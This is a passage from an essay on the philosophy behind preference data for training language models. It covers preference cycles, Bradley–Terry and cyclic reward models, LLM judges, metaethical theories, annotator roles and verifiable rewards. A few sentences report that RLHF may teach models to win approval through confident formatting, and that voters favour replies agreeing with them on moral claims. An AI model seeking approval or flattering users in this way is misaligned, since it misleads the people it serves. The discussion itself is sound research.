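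The standard reply is that transitivity is part of the meaning of any comparative, such as "taller than", so at least one of the judgements must be false. The last judgement is an obvious candidate, because nobody can imagine such durations. Alternatively, one of the steps may fail because, below some level of pain, extra duration no longer outweighs the drop in intensity. The chain of comparisons also breaks if two neighbouring pains are on a par, and this doesn't require the milder one to be better.

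Temkin's explanation is that different factors matter in different comparisons. Duration matters a great deal when comparing similar pains, but hardly at all when comparing agony with a slight ache. Chatbot replies don't involve such extremes, but the explanation could still apply if, for example, tone mattered only when comparing replies of similar accuracy. Critics can respond that an overall judgement should consider every relevant factor in every comparison.

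Many philosophers assume that "better than" cannot form cycles, and they reject principles that imply it can. Brian Hedden argues this way against the principle that an option is better overall if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone else. Suppose reply $X$ is better than reply $Y$ for one user, $Y$ is better than reply $Z$ for a second, and $Z$ is better than $X$ for a third, while for each user the other two pairs are on a par. The principle then ranks $X$ above $Y$, $Y$ above $Z$ and $Z$ above $X$. A developer who used this principle to choose between replies would run into the same cycle.

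### Cycles in one person's choices

People may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, even if "better than" can never form such a circle. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky had people choose between gambles from a series in which the prize fell from \$5 to \$4 as the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. The chances were shown as shaded parts of a disc, so those of neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart. Several participants tended to choose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours, but the better odds when they came from opposite ends of the series.

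Tversky selected his eight participants from 18 volunteers because they had shown signs of this pattern, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is. Later researchers disputed how many of the eight had truly cyclic preferences, because random variation can produce similar choices.

An annotator could do the same with a series of replies, each slightly warmer and slightly less accurate than the one before. If she doesn't notice the small losses of accuracy, she chooses the warmer reply in each neighboring pair, but she chooses the first reply over the last because the total loss is obvious. If her choices are judgments of quality, she has overlooked small but real differences, whereas if they are only preferences, no utility function fits them and a reward model has no underlying utility to recover.

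### Three criteria and a cycle

An annotator can also produce a cycle without missing anything. Suppose three replies rank as follows, where 3 is best:

| Reply | Accuracy | Clarity | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| $B$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| $C$ | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If she favours whichever reply is better on more criteria, she puts $A$ above $B$ (accuracy and clarity), $B$ above $C$ (accuracy and kindness) and $C$ above $A$ (clarity and kindness). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains cycles in general as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons. The mathematics is the same as for a majority cycle among voters, with criteria in place of people.

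A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the win rates exactly only if the log-odds around every loop add up to zero:

$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = 0$$

where $\ell_{AB}$ is the logarithm of the odds that $A$ beats $B$. If each favoured reply wins 80% of the time, each term is 1.39 and the sum is 4.16. When all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives every reply the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so it loses the whole pattern.

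If half the comparisons are between $A$ and $B$ and a quarter are between each of the other two pairs, the fitted order becomes $A, C, B$. The fitted model predicts that $A$ beats $C$ and $C$ beats $B$ 56% of the time each, when both actually happen only 20% of the time. The ranking depends entirely on which pairs the developer happened to collect.

The cycle comes from counting criteria without weighing them. If she assigned each criterion a fixed weight and added up the scores, her judgements would be transitive. But she would then have to say how much kindness makes up for a given loss of accuracy, and there may be no exact answer.

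### How often cycles appear

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences unless those preferences contain a cycle. If there are at least three annotators and their rankings vary as the paper assumes, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of outputs grows. Cycles could still be rare, because a large set of outputs contains a huge number of triples and only one of them has to form a cycle.

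Xing looked for cyclic patterns in 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 32 language models. Even the best-fitting set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained (measured by squared size), compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise ($p = 0.008$). Counting ties as half wins weakened the result ($p = 0.06$), and no individual loop stood out. Gaps in log-odds can fail to add up even when every majority follows one order, so the result doesn't establish that any cycle exists. Uneven attention is one possible cause, but it should make votes between hard-to-distinguish pairs less decisive, and Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between near-copies were more decisive.

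Developers often use language models as judges in place of people, and these judges sometimes produce cycles, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge that flipped a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so all three models were more consistent than chance.

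*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports inconsistent triples on 4% to 8% of instructions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and 21% to 23% with the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three competing models were similar in ability. Some of the inconsistency arose because the judges favoured a reply for its position, but GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even when swapping the order didn't change its choices. When the researchers averaged over all instructions and both orders, they found no cycles among the 20 competing models.

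### Preference models that allow cycles

Some recent reward models replace the single score with several numbers. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the General Preference Model, which assigns each output a vector. In the simplest version, the vector is a direction on a circle, and the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

$$s(i,j) = \lambda \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

where $\theta$ is an output's angle and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. Put $A$, $B$ and $C$ at 240°, 120° and 0°. Each then beats the next by $\lambda \sin 120°$, which gives the 80% cycle exactly if $\lambda$ is 1.6.

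This version can't add a fourth reply that beats all three, because a reply at any angle loses to or ties with at least one of them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that more dimensions can solve the problem for some cycles, but that no fixed number is enough for every cycle. They therefore add an ordinary score:

$$s(i,j) = (r_i - r_j) + \text{cyclic term}$$

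A reply that is much better overall can get a high $r$ and beat every other reply, while the second term represents any cycle among the remaining replies.

Huang and colleagues used replies rated on several criteria to build test data in which three replies formed a cycle and a fourth beat all three. Their model learned this pattern faster and more accurately than the General Preference Model. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, it averaged 70.95% with one base model and 57.63% with a smaller one, compared with 70.10% and 55.93% for Bradley–Terry. These gains are small, and removing individual parts of the design changed the average by up to about one point, sometimes improving it. The results are therefore weak evidence that the model's cyclic term captures cycles in real human preferences.

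Bakshi and colleagues found that statistical models that allow cycles predicted new Arena votes barely better than models that don't. Cycles might still be more common among replies to a single prompt, which a reward model has to rank, than among language models compared across many prompts.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* keeps the Bradley–Terry model as an approximation and corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. This makes sense if the cycles come from mistakes, but if they arise because there is no fixed way to trade one criterion off against another, it imposes an order that the annotators never gave.

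### Realism without a single scale

Realism about quality doesn't imply that all outputs fit on one scale. If Chang is right, the warm and precise replies can in fact be on a par, and an annotator who insists that one is better is then mistaken. If Rachels and Temkin are right, one output can in fact be better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first. An anti-realist can accept a single scale for one person whose tastes are complete and consistent.

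Cycles in the data don't refute realism either, because judges can be inconsistent about things that do have an order. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven language models compare pairs of US cities by population and pairs of isotopes by half-life, as well as jokes and moral dilemmas. They tested whether, when $A$ usually beats $B$ and $B$ usually beats $C$, $A$ beats $C$ at least as often as $A$ beats $B$ and at least as often as $B$ beats $C$. This condition is stricter than the absence of cycles. The models violated it more than independent noise around one ranking could explain, even on the factual questions and with the wording and presentation order held fixed.

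A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. One model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, behaved as if it sometimes ranked Denver third by population among 50 cities and sometimes 41st. Denver is the 19th largest US city. Chawla and colleagues attribute such patterns to persistent confusion about particular items, although they haven't independently confirmed that the separate rankings exist inside the models. On moral dilemmas, similar mixtures might reflect different values instead of confusion. Census figures show that the population judgements were mistaken, which the pattern of choices alone would not show.

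## What kind of fact "better" could be

A census can settle which of two cities is larger, but whether anything could settle which of two replies is better depends partly on what the replies are supposed to be.

In *Good and Evil* (1956), the philosopher Peter Geach pointed out that what "good" means depends on the noun it describes, as with "big". A big flea, for example, is not a big animal. "Red" is different. If one person sees that a distant object is red and another sees that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car, but nobody could find out that it is a good car by learning separately that it is good and that it is a car.

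On Geach's account, what makes something good depends on what kind of thing it is. Somebody who understands cricket but cares nothing for it can describe a good batting wicket without asking what fans like. The traits that make a knife good have little in common with those that make a stomach good, but this doesn't make "good" ambiguous or a matter of taste. Geach compares this to squaring, where the multiplier changes from number to number but each number still has exactly one square.

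A summary is supposed to convey the main points of a longer text, so one that reverses the text's conclusion is worse than one that gets it right. That judgment doesn't depend on any moral fact. An annotator who is asked which summary is better and picks the inaccurate one because it is funnier has made a mistake. The quality reading can therefore be correct about many comparisons even if there are no moral facts.

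Vaguer nouns don't supply a standard in this way. Geach thought it senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event, because "event" is too empty a word. "Output" and "response" are nearly as empty. An annotator who has to pick the better response must decide whether to judge it as, say, an explanation or as comfort, and another annotator may decide differently.

Geach also held that someone who wants a thing of a certain kind will normally choose the one she thinks is good. This is a reason to treat choices as evidence of quality, but only when the chooser wants the thing. A contractor who compares 200 summaries for pay may not want any of them.

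Critics reply that a thing can be simply bad without being bad of its kind. An email that tricks pensioners out of their savings is bad, even though it may be an excellent phishing email. Geach could answer that sending it is a bad human act, but he admitted that it is much harder to work out what "good human act" means from "human act" than what "good knife" means from "knife".

### Five kinds of standard

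Questions to annotators can involve at least five standards:

| Standard | Example question | What makes an answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Which reply gives the right number of electors? | The actual number |
| Fitness for a stated purpose | Which summary would better help an editor decide whether to read the report? | How well each would help |
| Community convention | Which joke would fewer people here find offensive? | What people in the community think |
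| Taste | Which poem is more beautiful? | Perhaps the annotator's own response, perhaps that of good critics |
| Moral value | Which reply is fairer to the user's partner? | Disputed |

Conventions depend on people's attitudes, but an annotator can still be wrong about them, because her own attitude doesn't determine what the community thinks. Coyne notes that annotators can provide evidence of a community's views either by being good at detecting those views or by forming a representative sample of the people who hold them.

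A single choice can involve all five standards, and someone has to decide how much each counts. That decision may itself be moral, as when a kind reply is less accurate than a blunt one.

Developers often want to know which outputs are acceptable, and even a perfect moral ranking wouldn't show that. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, distinguish evaluative terms such as "good" and "better" from terms such as "right" and "forbidden". Goodness comes in degrees and depends on the alternatives, whereas an action is either right or wrong. If two replies both explain how to make nerve gas, one may be better than the other, but it is wrong to give either.

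### What the theories claim

Suppose a user admits to reading her partner's private messages and asks whether that was wrong. Reply $A$ gently tells her it was, while reply $B$ tells her that her suspicions gave her the right to look. An annotator judges $B$ morally better, and philosophers disagree about what would make that judgment mistaken.

| Theory | What "$A$ is morally better than $B$" means | When the annotator is mistaken |
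|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalist realism | $A$ is better whatever anyone thinks, and this is not a natural fact | If $A$ is better, even if everyone would favour $B$ on reflection |
| Naturalist realism | $A$ has more of some natural property, such as serving people's interests | If $A$ has more of that property |
| Response-dependence | Suitable people would favour $A$ under suitable conditions | If those people would favour $A$ |
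| Constructivism | $A$ comes out better from the standpoint of someone's values, once they are consistent | If her own values, made consistent, support $A$ |
| Expressivism | The speaker expresses an attitude in favour of $A$ | Calling her mistaken expresses disagreement with her attitude |
| Relativism | $A$ is better by the standards of a particular culture or person | If the relevant standards favour $A$ |
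| Error theory | $A$ has an objective value that $B$ lacks | Always, because nothing has such value |

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) defines realism as the claim that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including our desires and considered judgements. Non-naturalists add that these truths can't be reduced to natural facts and, on Street's definition, play no part in causal explanations. *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (Enoch, 2008) defends a view of this kind, called Robust Realism. Enoch claims this only of some moral truths, so he can accept that other values are local to a culture. For Derek Parfit, another non-naturalist, the fact that a reply would cause pointless suffering is a reason not to give it, whether or not anybody cares.

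Worsnip describes Enoch's main argument for believing in such truths. We believe in things such as electrons because we need them to explain what we observe. Enoch argues that we likewise need truths about what we should do in order to deliberate. An annotator who agonises over replies $A$ and $B$ does seem to be looking for a correct answer, not choosing by taste as they might with ice cream. One objection is that an assumption can be unavoidable and still be false. Enoch challenges his opponents to explain why being indispensable for explanation should justify belief if being indispensable for deliberation doesn't.

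Naturalist realists hold that value is identical to some natural property, or consists of natural facts, much as water is H₂O. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton proposed that what is morally right is what would be rational from a social point of view that counts everyone's interests equally. Whether reply $A$ or reply $B$ does better by this standard depends partly on how trust works in relationships, which psychologists could study. Street counts only some naturalist views as realist, because others make the relevant natural facts depend on people's attitudes.

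David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) is the classic source for response-dependence. Hume thought beauty lies in the perceiver's feelings, but he also found it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby alongside Milton. His standard was the joint verdict of good critics, who have good sense, fine perception, practice, experience of comparing works, and no prejudice. In a story he retells from *Don Quixote*, two men taste wine from the same barrel, and people laugh when one detects leather and the other iron. When the barrel is emptied, an old key on a leather strap is found at the bottom, which shows that both men had tasted something real that others missed. Hume also accepted that some differences in taste are blameless, since a reader may love Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty.

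David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) defines a value more exactly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing something means desiring to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we have imagined the thing as fully as possible. An annotator who enjoys flattery but wishes she didn't might therefore choose a flattering reply without valuing flattery.

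Street's example of constructivism concerns a person's reasons. A judgement about what someone has reason to do is true if it would be among her judgements in *reflective equilibrium*, the state she would reach by adjusting her judgements until they fit together. Someone who thinks out-group membership is a reason to treat a person worse is mistaken if that judgement wouldn't survive the process. Likewise, the annotator who favours reply $B$ may believe that nobody should read her own messages without asking, and may be unable to find a relevant difference between the two cases.

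Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard start from what people do when they make moral judgements. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard argued that people who make such judgements express their acceptance of norms instead of describing a fact. With his quasi-realism, Blackburn tries to explain how expressivists can still talk about truth and error. On his account, someone who admits that she might be wrong about privacy is, roughly, admitting that a better-informed or more sensitive version of her outlook might reject her present view. Realists can easily explain how she could also admit to a mistake so deep that no improvement she would recognise could remove it, but this is harder for Blackburn to explain.

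*Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) describes relativism as the view that the truth of moral judgements varies with cultural, social or individual perspectives, so no moral truths are universal. On this view, two annotators from different cultures could choose opposite replies and both be right. Either could also be wrong if she misapplied her own culture's standards.

J. L. Mackie, who defended error theory in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), agreed with realists that moral claims are about objective values, but he thought there were no such values and concluded that the claims are false. On his view, the annotator is mistaken in thinking $B$ morally better, and she would also have been mistaken if she had chosen $A$ as morally better. But Mackie accepted that people can grade apples or judge sheepdog trials correctly by agreed standards. An error theorist can therefore agree that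 one summary is better than another as a summary.

Most anti-realists can agree that annotators make mistakes, even about moral value. Street stresses that anti-realists needn't think a judgement is true just because someone makes it. They deny only that there are truths about value independent of the whole set of attitudes that people hold or would hold on reflection. The dispute with realists is clearest when everyone is fully informed, has consistent values, has thought hard about the question and favours reply $B$. A realist can maintain that they may all be wrong. Annotators who choose quickly between unfamiliar texts are far from meeting these conditions, so both sides can count many of the same choices as errors.

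### The argument from disagreement

Persistent disagreement among annotators does not by itself show that there is no fact for them to be right about. Enoch gives the example of slavery, which the ancient Greeks thought permissible and we don't. It doesn't follow that there is no truth about slavery, because the Greeks may have been wrong. Adding the premise that neither side is wrong assumes most of what the argument from disagreement was supposed to prove.

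Some people also worry that calling another culture's values mistaken is arrogant. Enoch replies that this worry may be a reason to keep quiet, but it is not evidence about whether the values are mistaken.

Mackie's version is better. As Enoch reconstructs it, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral disagreement is deep and widespread.
2. The best explanation is that people's moral opinions reflect their cultures and ways of life, not an independent moral reality that some perceive better than others.
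3. So moral opinions don't reflect such a reality.

A realist could still accept all of this and insist that moral facts exist but nobody's opinions reflect them. Enoch admits that this would be little comfort, since it means giving up on moral knowledge. It would also rule out the quality reading of moral comparisons, which requires annotators to detect the facts.

Enoch therefore looks for other explanations. Some apparent moral disagreements are about ordinary facts. People who treat the dead differently, for example, may disagree about what happens after death. He doubts that this explains all moral disagreement, because a Nazi wouldn't become a defender of human rights by learning the physiology of pain. He adds that moral questions are complicated, people reason carelessly, and many find it hard to imagine somebody else's position.

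Enoch's most important explanation of moral disagreement is self-interest. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. Accepting their argument would mean giving up most of what we own or thinking less of ourselves, so it is not surprising that nearly everybody disagrees with them. Self-interest also helps explain why mathematicians disagree less, since they usually have less at stake. Enoch adds that it would be surprising if people took sides against their own interests, for example if the American South had condemned slavery and the North had defended it.

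Self-interest doesn't explain most of the disagreements that researchers have found among annotators. A contractor gains nothing when a 53-word reply about necklaces beats a 356-word one, and she can see everything relevant about both, so a difference in taste is the more natural explanation. Moral questions about a user's own behaviour are different, because people like to hear that they did nothing wrong. This fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that Chatbot Arena voters strongly prefer agreement on moral and interpersonal claims. The argument from disagreement therefore works better against facts about reply length than against moral facts, its usual target.

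There may still be no fact about some hard moral cases, but this wouldn't make both sides right. Enoch points out that if it is indeterminate whether abortion is permissible, anyone who thinks it is definitely permissible or definitely impermissible is mistaken.

### The argument from evolution

Street argues that realists can't explain how our values came to match truths that don't depend on our attitudes. She starts from natural selection's influence on those values. People nearly everywhere think they have stronger duties to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness with kindness. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants.

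Street thinks that evolution influenced moral judgements indirectly. It shaped more basic tendencies to feel that something calls for a response, which chimpanzees seem to share, and those tendencies influenced the judgements that people later formed. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might feel that killing another male's offspring was called for, and human morality would probably look very different. Street calls these claims speculative and makes her argument conditional on their being roughly right.

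A realist has to decide whether these evolutionary pressures are related to the truth about value. If they aren't, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which could get there only by luck. Careful reflection wouldn't fix this, because people can test a value judgement only against their other value judgements, which evolution also influenced.

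The realist might instead claim that the pressures are related to the truth, and that our ancestors survived because they could perceive what was really valuable. Parfit suggested that natural selection may have given humans the ability to respond to reasons, as it gave giraffes long necks. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and argues that another is better. Our ancestors' feeling that they should return favours helped them because it made them return favours, just as a reflex helps by pulling a hand away from a hot surface. This explanation works whether or not the feeling was correct. It is also simpler and clearer, and better explains why people value some things and not others.

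An anti-realist doesn't face the same problem. If truths about value depend on our attitudes, we would expect them to fit the attitudes evolution gave us.

Pain looks like a counterexample to the view that badness depends on attitudes, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street asks what the realist means by "pain". If a sensation can count as pain even when the patient enjoys it, it is not obvious that he has a reason to stop it. If it counts as pain only when he dislikes it, its badness depends on his attitude.

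Realists have defended both responses. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, instead starts from the assumption that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution favours attitudes that help creatures survive, so on that assumption it pushes creatures towards valuing something good. The attitudes and the truths match even though neither produced the other, just as two clocks agree if the same person set them both.

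Skarsaune argues in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that Street's dilemma poses no new problem for realists. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, he says, evolution has pushed our beliefs about value towards the truth. If not, many of those beliefs are wrong, and a realist should accept that.

One objection to Enoch is that he relies on the judgement that survival is good, which evolution would have led us to make whether or not it was true. He could reply that we can't show our eyesight to be reliable without eventually relying on observation either. But a reflective species that had evolved like Street's lions could likewise assume that spreading its own offspring was good, and conclude that evolution had guided it to the truth. Enoch's reply shows how realism could be compatible with reliable moral judgement, but it gives no independent evidence that human moral judgement, or an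 annotator's, is reliable.

Street's argument casts doubt only on the claim that moral comparisons measure attitude-independent value. It doesn't challenge comparisons of accuracy, which people can check against the world, or show that annotators are poor judges of constructivist or response-dependent truths.

### What follows if there are no facts

The claim that AI developers should maximise some total or average of people's preferences doesn't follow from these arguments, because it is itself a claim about what people should do. If no such claim is true, this one isn't either. An expressivist can endorse it, but only as one of many attitudes she might have had.

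Even if there were no moral facts, a developer would still have to choose how to combine people's preferences. Borda scores, average utility and maximal lotteries can favour different outputs for the same population, so choosing between them means deciding whose wishes should prevail.

One possible extra premise is that everyone's wishes deserve equal weight. This is plausible when two nurses disagree about what colour to paint a waiting room, but not when they disagree about the dose of a drug. A developer who wants to give everyone's wishes equal weight in moral disagreements has to argue that these are more like the disagreement about paint. Coyne suggests a different premise, that a representative group of annotators might have the authority to settle a question, if the designers consent, without claiming to have found the correct answer. Realists can accept either premise, and some even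 believe that satisfying people's preferences is what objectively matters, so combining preferences doesn't commit a developer to anti-realism.

### What follows if there are facts

Realism doesn't imply that majorities are right. As Enoch points out, it is a claim about which truths exist, not about whether our opinions reflect them. The jury theorems give reason to trust the majority's judgment only if annotators are competent and their errors are sufficiently independent.

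Both conditions are doubtful for moral questions. If evolution has pushed everybody's values away from the truth in the same direction, hiring more annotators adds more people with the same error. Shared interests can have a similar effect. Suppose 95% of well-off annotators would reject Singer's view about famine relief if it were false, and 85% would reject it if it were true. A large majority would reject it in both cases, so the majority's verdict is no evidence about whether the view is true. The exact percentage would be informative only to somebody who already knew how strongly self-interest affects the answers.

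### Informed preference

A middle position is that the better output is the one people would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. On this view, an annotator who is taken in by the false election figures is mistaken by the standard of what she herself would prefer if she knew the facts. Different people can therefore have different correct answers, as in the voter-specific version of the jury theorem.

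Railton developed an account of this kind to explain what is good for a person. He describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for him even though he has no desire for them.

It matters that the informed Lonnie is choosing for the uninformed one. A user who knew everything about US elections would have no use for either reply, but she could still judge which would have helped her more when she knew nothing.

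The main difficulty is specifying the ideal conditions. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators choose the fluent reply. When they learn the correct figures, 70 choose the apology. They then learn that this user only wants a rough idea of what the Electoral College is, and 55 choose the fluent reply. Each step adds true, relevant information and changes the winner. Requiring full information avoids an arbitrary stopping point, but nobody has it, so nobody can check what people would choose if they did.

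Information can also change what people like. Reading ten thousand summaries might give an annotator the practice that Hume expected of a critic, but it might also make her impatient with the plain summaries that suit most readers. If the order in which she reads them affects her final taste, there may be no single answer to what she would prefer if fully informed. Different people might reach different preferences even under the same ideal conditions. Lewis accepted this possibility, so on his view what counts as valuable can depend on who "we" are.

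Defining ideal conditions as those in which people judge correctly would be circular, since the conditions are supposed to explain what correctness is. Defining them as full information and consistent reasoning avoids this circularity, but a well-informed and consistent sadist might still prefer cruel replies. A theorist can accept that cruelty is good by the sadist's standards, or can add sympathy to the ideal conditions and defend that choice on moral grounds. Some corrections, such as telling annotators the right number of electors, are much less controversial because they would improve annotators' choices under almost any definition of ideal conditions.

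### Metaethics and AI training

Recent papers applying these ideas to AI disagree about whose values a model learns in training. Lu argues that what people now call AI ethics only extends the ethics of AI's designers, and sometimes its users, because engineers decide which values to train into a model and how. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that RLHF doesn't train models on ethical principles. Annotators are rarely experts in ethics, and she thinks they reward superficial formatting and apparent confidence, so a model learns to win approval.

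The evidence from comparisons doesn't fully support either view. Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with their own crowdworkers, so designers' values don't pass unchanged into the training data. Approval isn't always superficial either, since the crowdworkers Sharma and colleagues tested on misconceptions tended to prefer the truth. They may not do as well on moral questions.

Sekatskaya and Lu also differ in what they expect from more advanced systems. Sekatskaya observes that humans have no agreed list of moral values but doesn't conclude that no correct list exists. She thinks that if realism is true, AI systems might discover moral truths for themselves and come to share them with us, though she expects this to fail if humans try to impose values by force. Lu thinks humans and AI systems might converge on some moral judgements, but points out that a failure to converge wouldn't refute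 universal moral truth, because either side could be badly mistaken.

Street's argument gives a reason for caution about such discoveries. Reflection has to start from existing value judgements, and a language model gets its starting point largely from human writing and feedback. If human values don't track attitude-independent truths, a model that reasons carefully from them has no obvious way to reach those truths. The same reasoning could be valuable if constructivism is correct, because it might show what people's own values imply.

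Knoks and Slavkovik criticise developers for relying on human feedback without asking whether it is suitable for teaching morality. They add that the decisions of a model trained this way can be justified only as maximising the reward, which is uninformative. They also imagine someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. An annotator can similarly choose the morally better reply for a morally irrelevant reason, and the comparison won't record that reason.

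## What each view implies for the design of reward models

A developer who knows what "better" means for a particular question still has to decide who should answer it, how to word it, and what to do when the answers differ. Coyne argues that these decisions depend on what the developer wants annotators to do, and describes three possible roles.

### Three roles for annotators

Annotators can *extend* the judgement of the designers, who don't have time to compare every output themselves. An annotator in this role should answer as she thinks the designers would, and if they disagree with her answer, they have no reason to keep it.

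Annotators can also supply *evidence*. They may know or notice things the designers don't, so it would be irrational to ignore them. Their evidence can be about a fact, such as whether a claim is true, or about a community's views, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive.

Finally, annotators can exercise *authority*, meaning their answers count because of who they are. Coyne compares annotators in this role to a small legislature, whose decision gives designers a reason to act even if it doesn't change their minds. He doubts that a lone contractor has this standing, but thinks a random or representative group could acquire it if the designers agreed to be bound by its decisions. One objection is that designers hire the annotators and write the rules, so they can't be subject to the annotators' authority. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies that then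 supervise them. The comparison is fair only if the designers keep to the arrangement when they dislike the result, but a company can usually discard a dataset without telling anyone.

Each role calls for different choices:

| Role | Whom to select | Example question | How to check the answers | What to train on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Which best fits company policy?" | Designers' own labels, or agreement between annotators | Usually a single label |
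| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement between annotators | Usually a single label |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither of these checks | The share who gave each answer |
| Authority | A random or representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither of these checks | Whatever is fair, often the majority's choice |

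Agreement among annotators is a weak check on facts, because an output can mislead them all in the same way. Coyne treats tests against the designers' labels as a sign of extension, but whether they are depends on where the labels come from. If a designer copies the right dose from a drug reference, an annotator who gives a different dose has made a factual error, whatever the designer thinks.

A varied group of annotators is also useful for a different reason in each role. To find out what a community thinks, a developer needs annotators from each part of it in proportion to that part's size. To find out what harms people, the developer needs a wide range of annotators more than a proportional sample, since people in a particular situation may notice harms that others miss. A group that makes up 1% of the population would supply one annotator in a proportional sample of 100, but a developer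 looking for harms might recruit 20 from that group.

Coyne considers extension and authority incompatible, because choosing annotators for their agreement with the designers removes the independence that gives them authority. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because matching the designers' opinion is a different goal from finding the truth. They don't conflict when the designers want annotators to find the truth or to report the community's views. Evidence and authority are easier to combine.

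Mixing incompatible annotator roles causes several problems. A developer who recruits people to find out what a community's standards are defeats her own purpose if she then drops those who disagree with her. If instructions are vague, some annotators will guess what the company wants while others report their own views, and the reward model learns a mixture of both. A company may also tell the public that independent people made a decision that it made itself, which seems to shift responsibility for any harm away from the company.

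### How three projects used their annotators

Coyne classifies the InstructGPT project as extension. He quotes Ouyang and colleagues, who write that they are aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Their procedure supports this reading. They favoured labelling candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time on comparisons and on flagging sensitive text. They also wrote the instructions and answered labellers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

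However, that sentence is the second of four caveats about whose preferences the model follows. The researchers first name the labelers, and later the customers whose prompts they used, who came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. They say they aren't claiming that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. Extension therefore describes how they chose and instructed labelers better than it describes their view of the result. The screening also doesn't seem to have made the labelers more uniform. Screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group hired without the screening test.

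Coyne reads Bai and colleagues as using annotators' judgements as evidence, and their paper largely supports this reading. They let crowdworkers interpret the criteria, didn't filter workers by agreement, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. They selected people for the quality of their writing, on the untested assumption that good writers would also be good judges. Coyne criticises them for diluting the crowdworkers' judgement by discussing hard cases on Slack, but Bai and colleagues describe the Slack channel as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems.

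A better criticism is that about 20 people had produced 80% of the data when the researchers made their selection. Each person also judged replies in her own conversation, so a typical pair had one judge and no other judgments to offset her errors. The reward model could still average out some errors across similar pairs.

*BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgements made by 70 full-time crowdworkers, is a clearer case of extension. A quality-control team reviewed the work against the researchers' standards and required 90% agreement in the batches it inspected. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Early on, researchers and annotators disagreed about how much a response's harmlessness depends on its correctness, and about how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. The researchers blamed their own oversimplified criteria. The rise in agreement shows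 that annotators learned the researchers' standard, which is what extension requires, but not that the standard was right about topics such as gun control.

### Questions with checkable answers

When software can check an answer, a developer may not need human comparisons. A *verifiable reward* replaces the reward model with this check. The language model solves a maths problem or writes a program, and software compares the solution with a known answer or runs a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails, so confident wording and agreement with the user don't raise it.

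However, the check may cover only part of the task. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, rewarding a model when its programs passed two easy tests hardly made the programs more correct. A check on the final answer also gives full reward to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and a guess on a yes-or-no question passes half the time. Most requests, including those for advice, have no automatic check.

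The next option is to ask experts. A developer can identify them by mixing in questions with known answers, then weight each annotator by the logarithm of her odds of being right, as in Young's rule for committees. If a pharmacist is right 95% of the time and other annotators 65%, her weight is 2.94 and theirs 0.62, so it takes five of them to outvote her. A single test answer can change these weights a lot. If she got 19 of 20 test questions right, one more mistake would cut her weight to 2.20. Without known answers, the developer can use the Dawid–Skene method to estimate reliability from the votes, but it can underrate competent annotators who have unusual taste.

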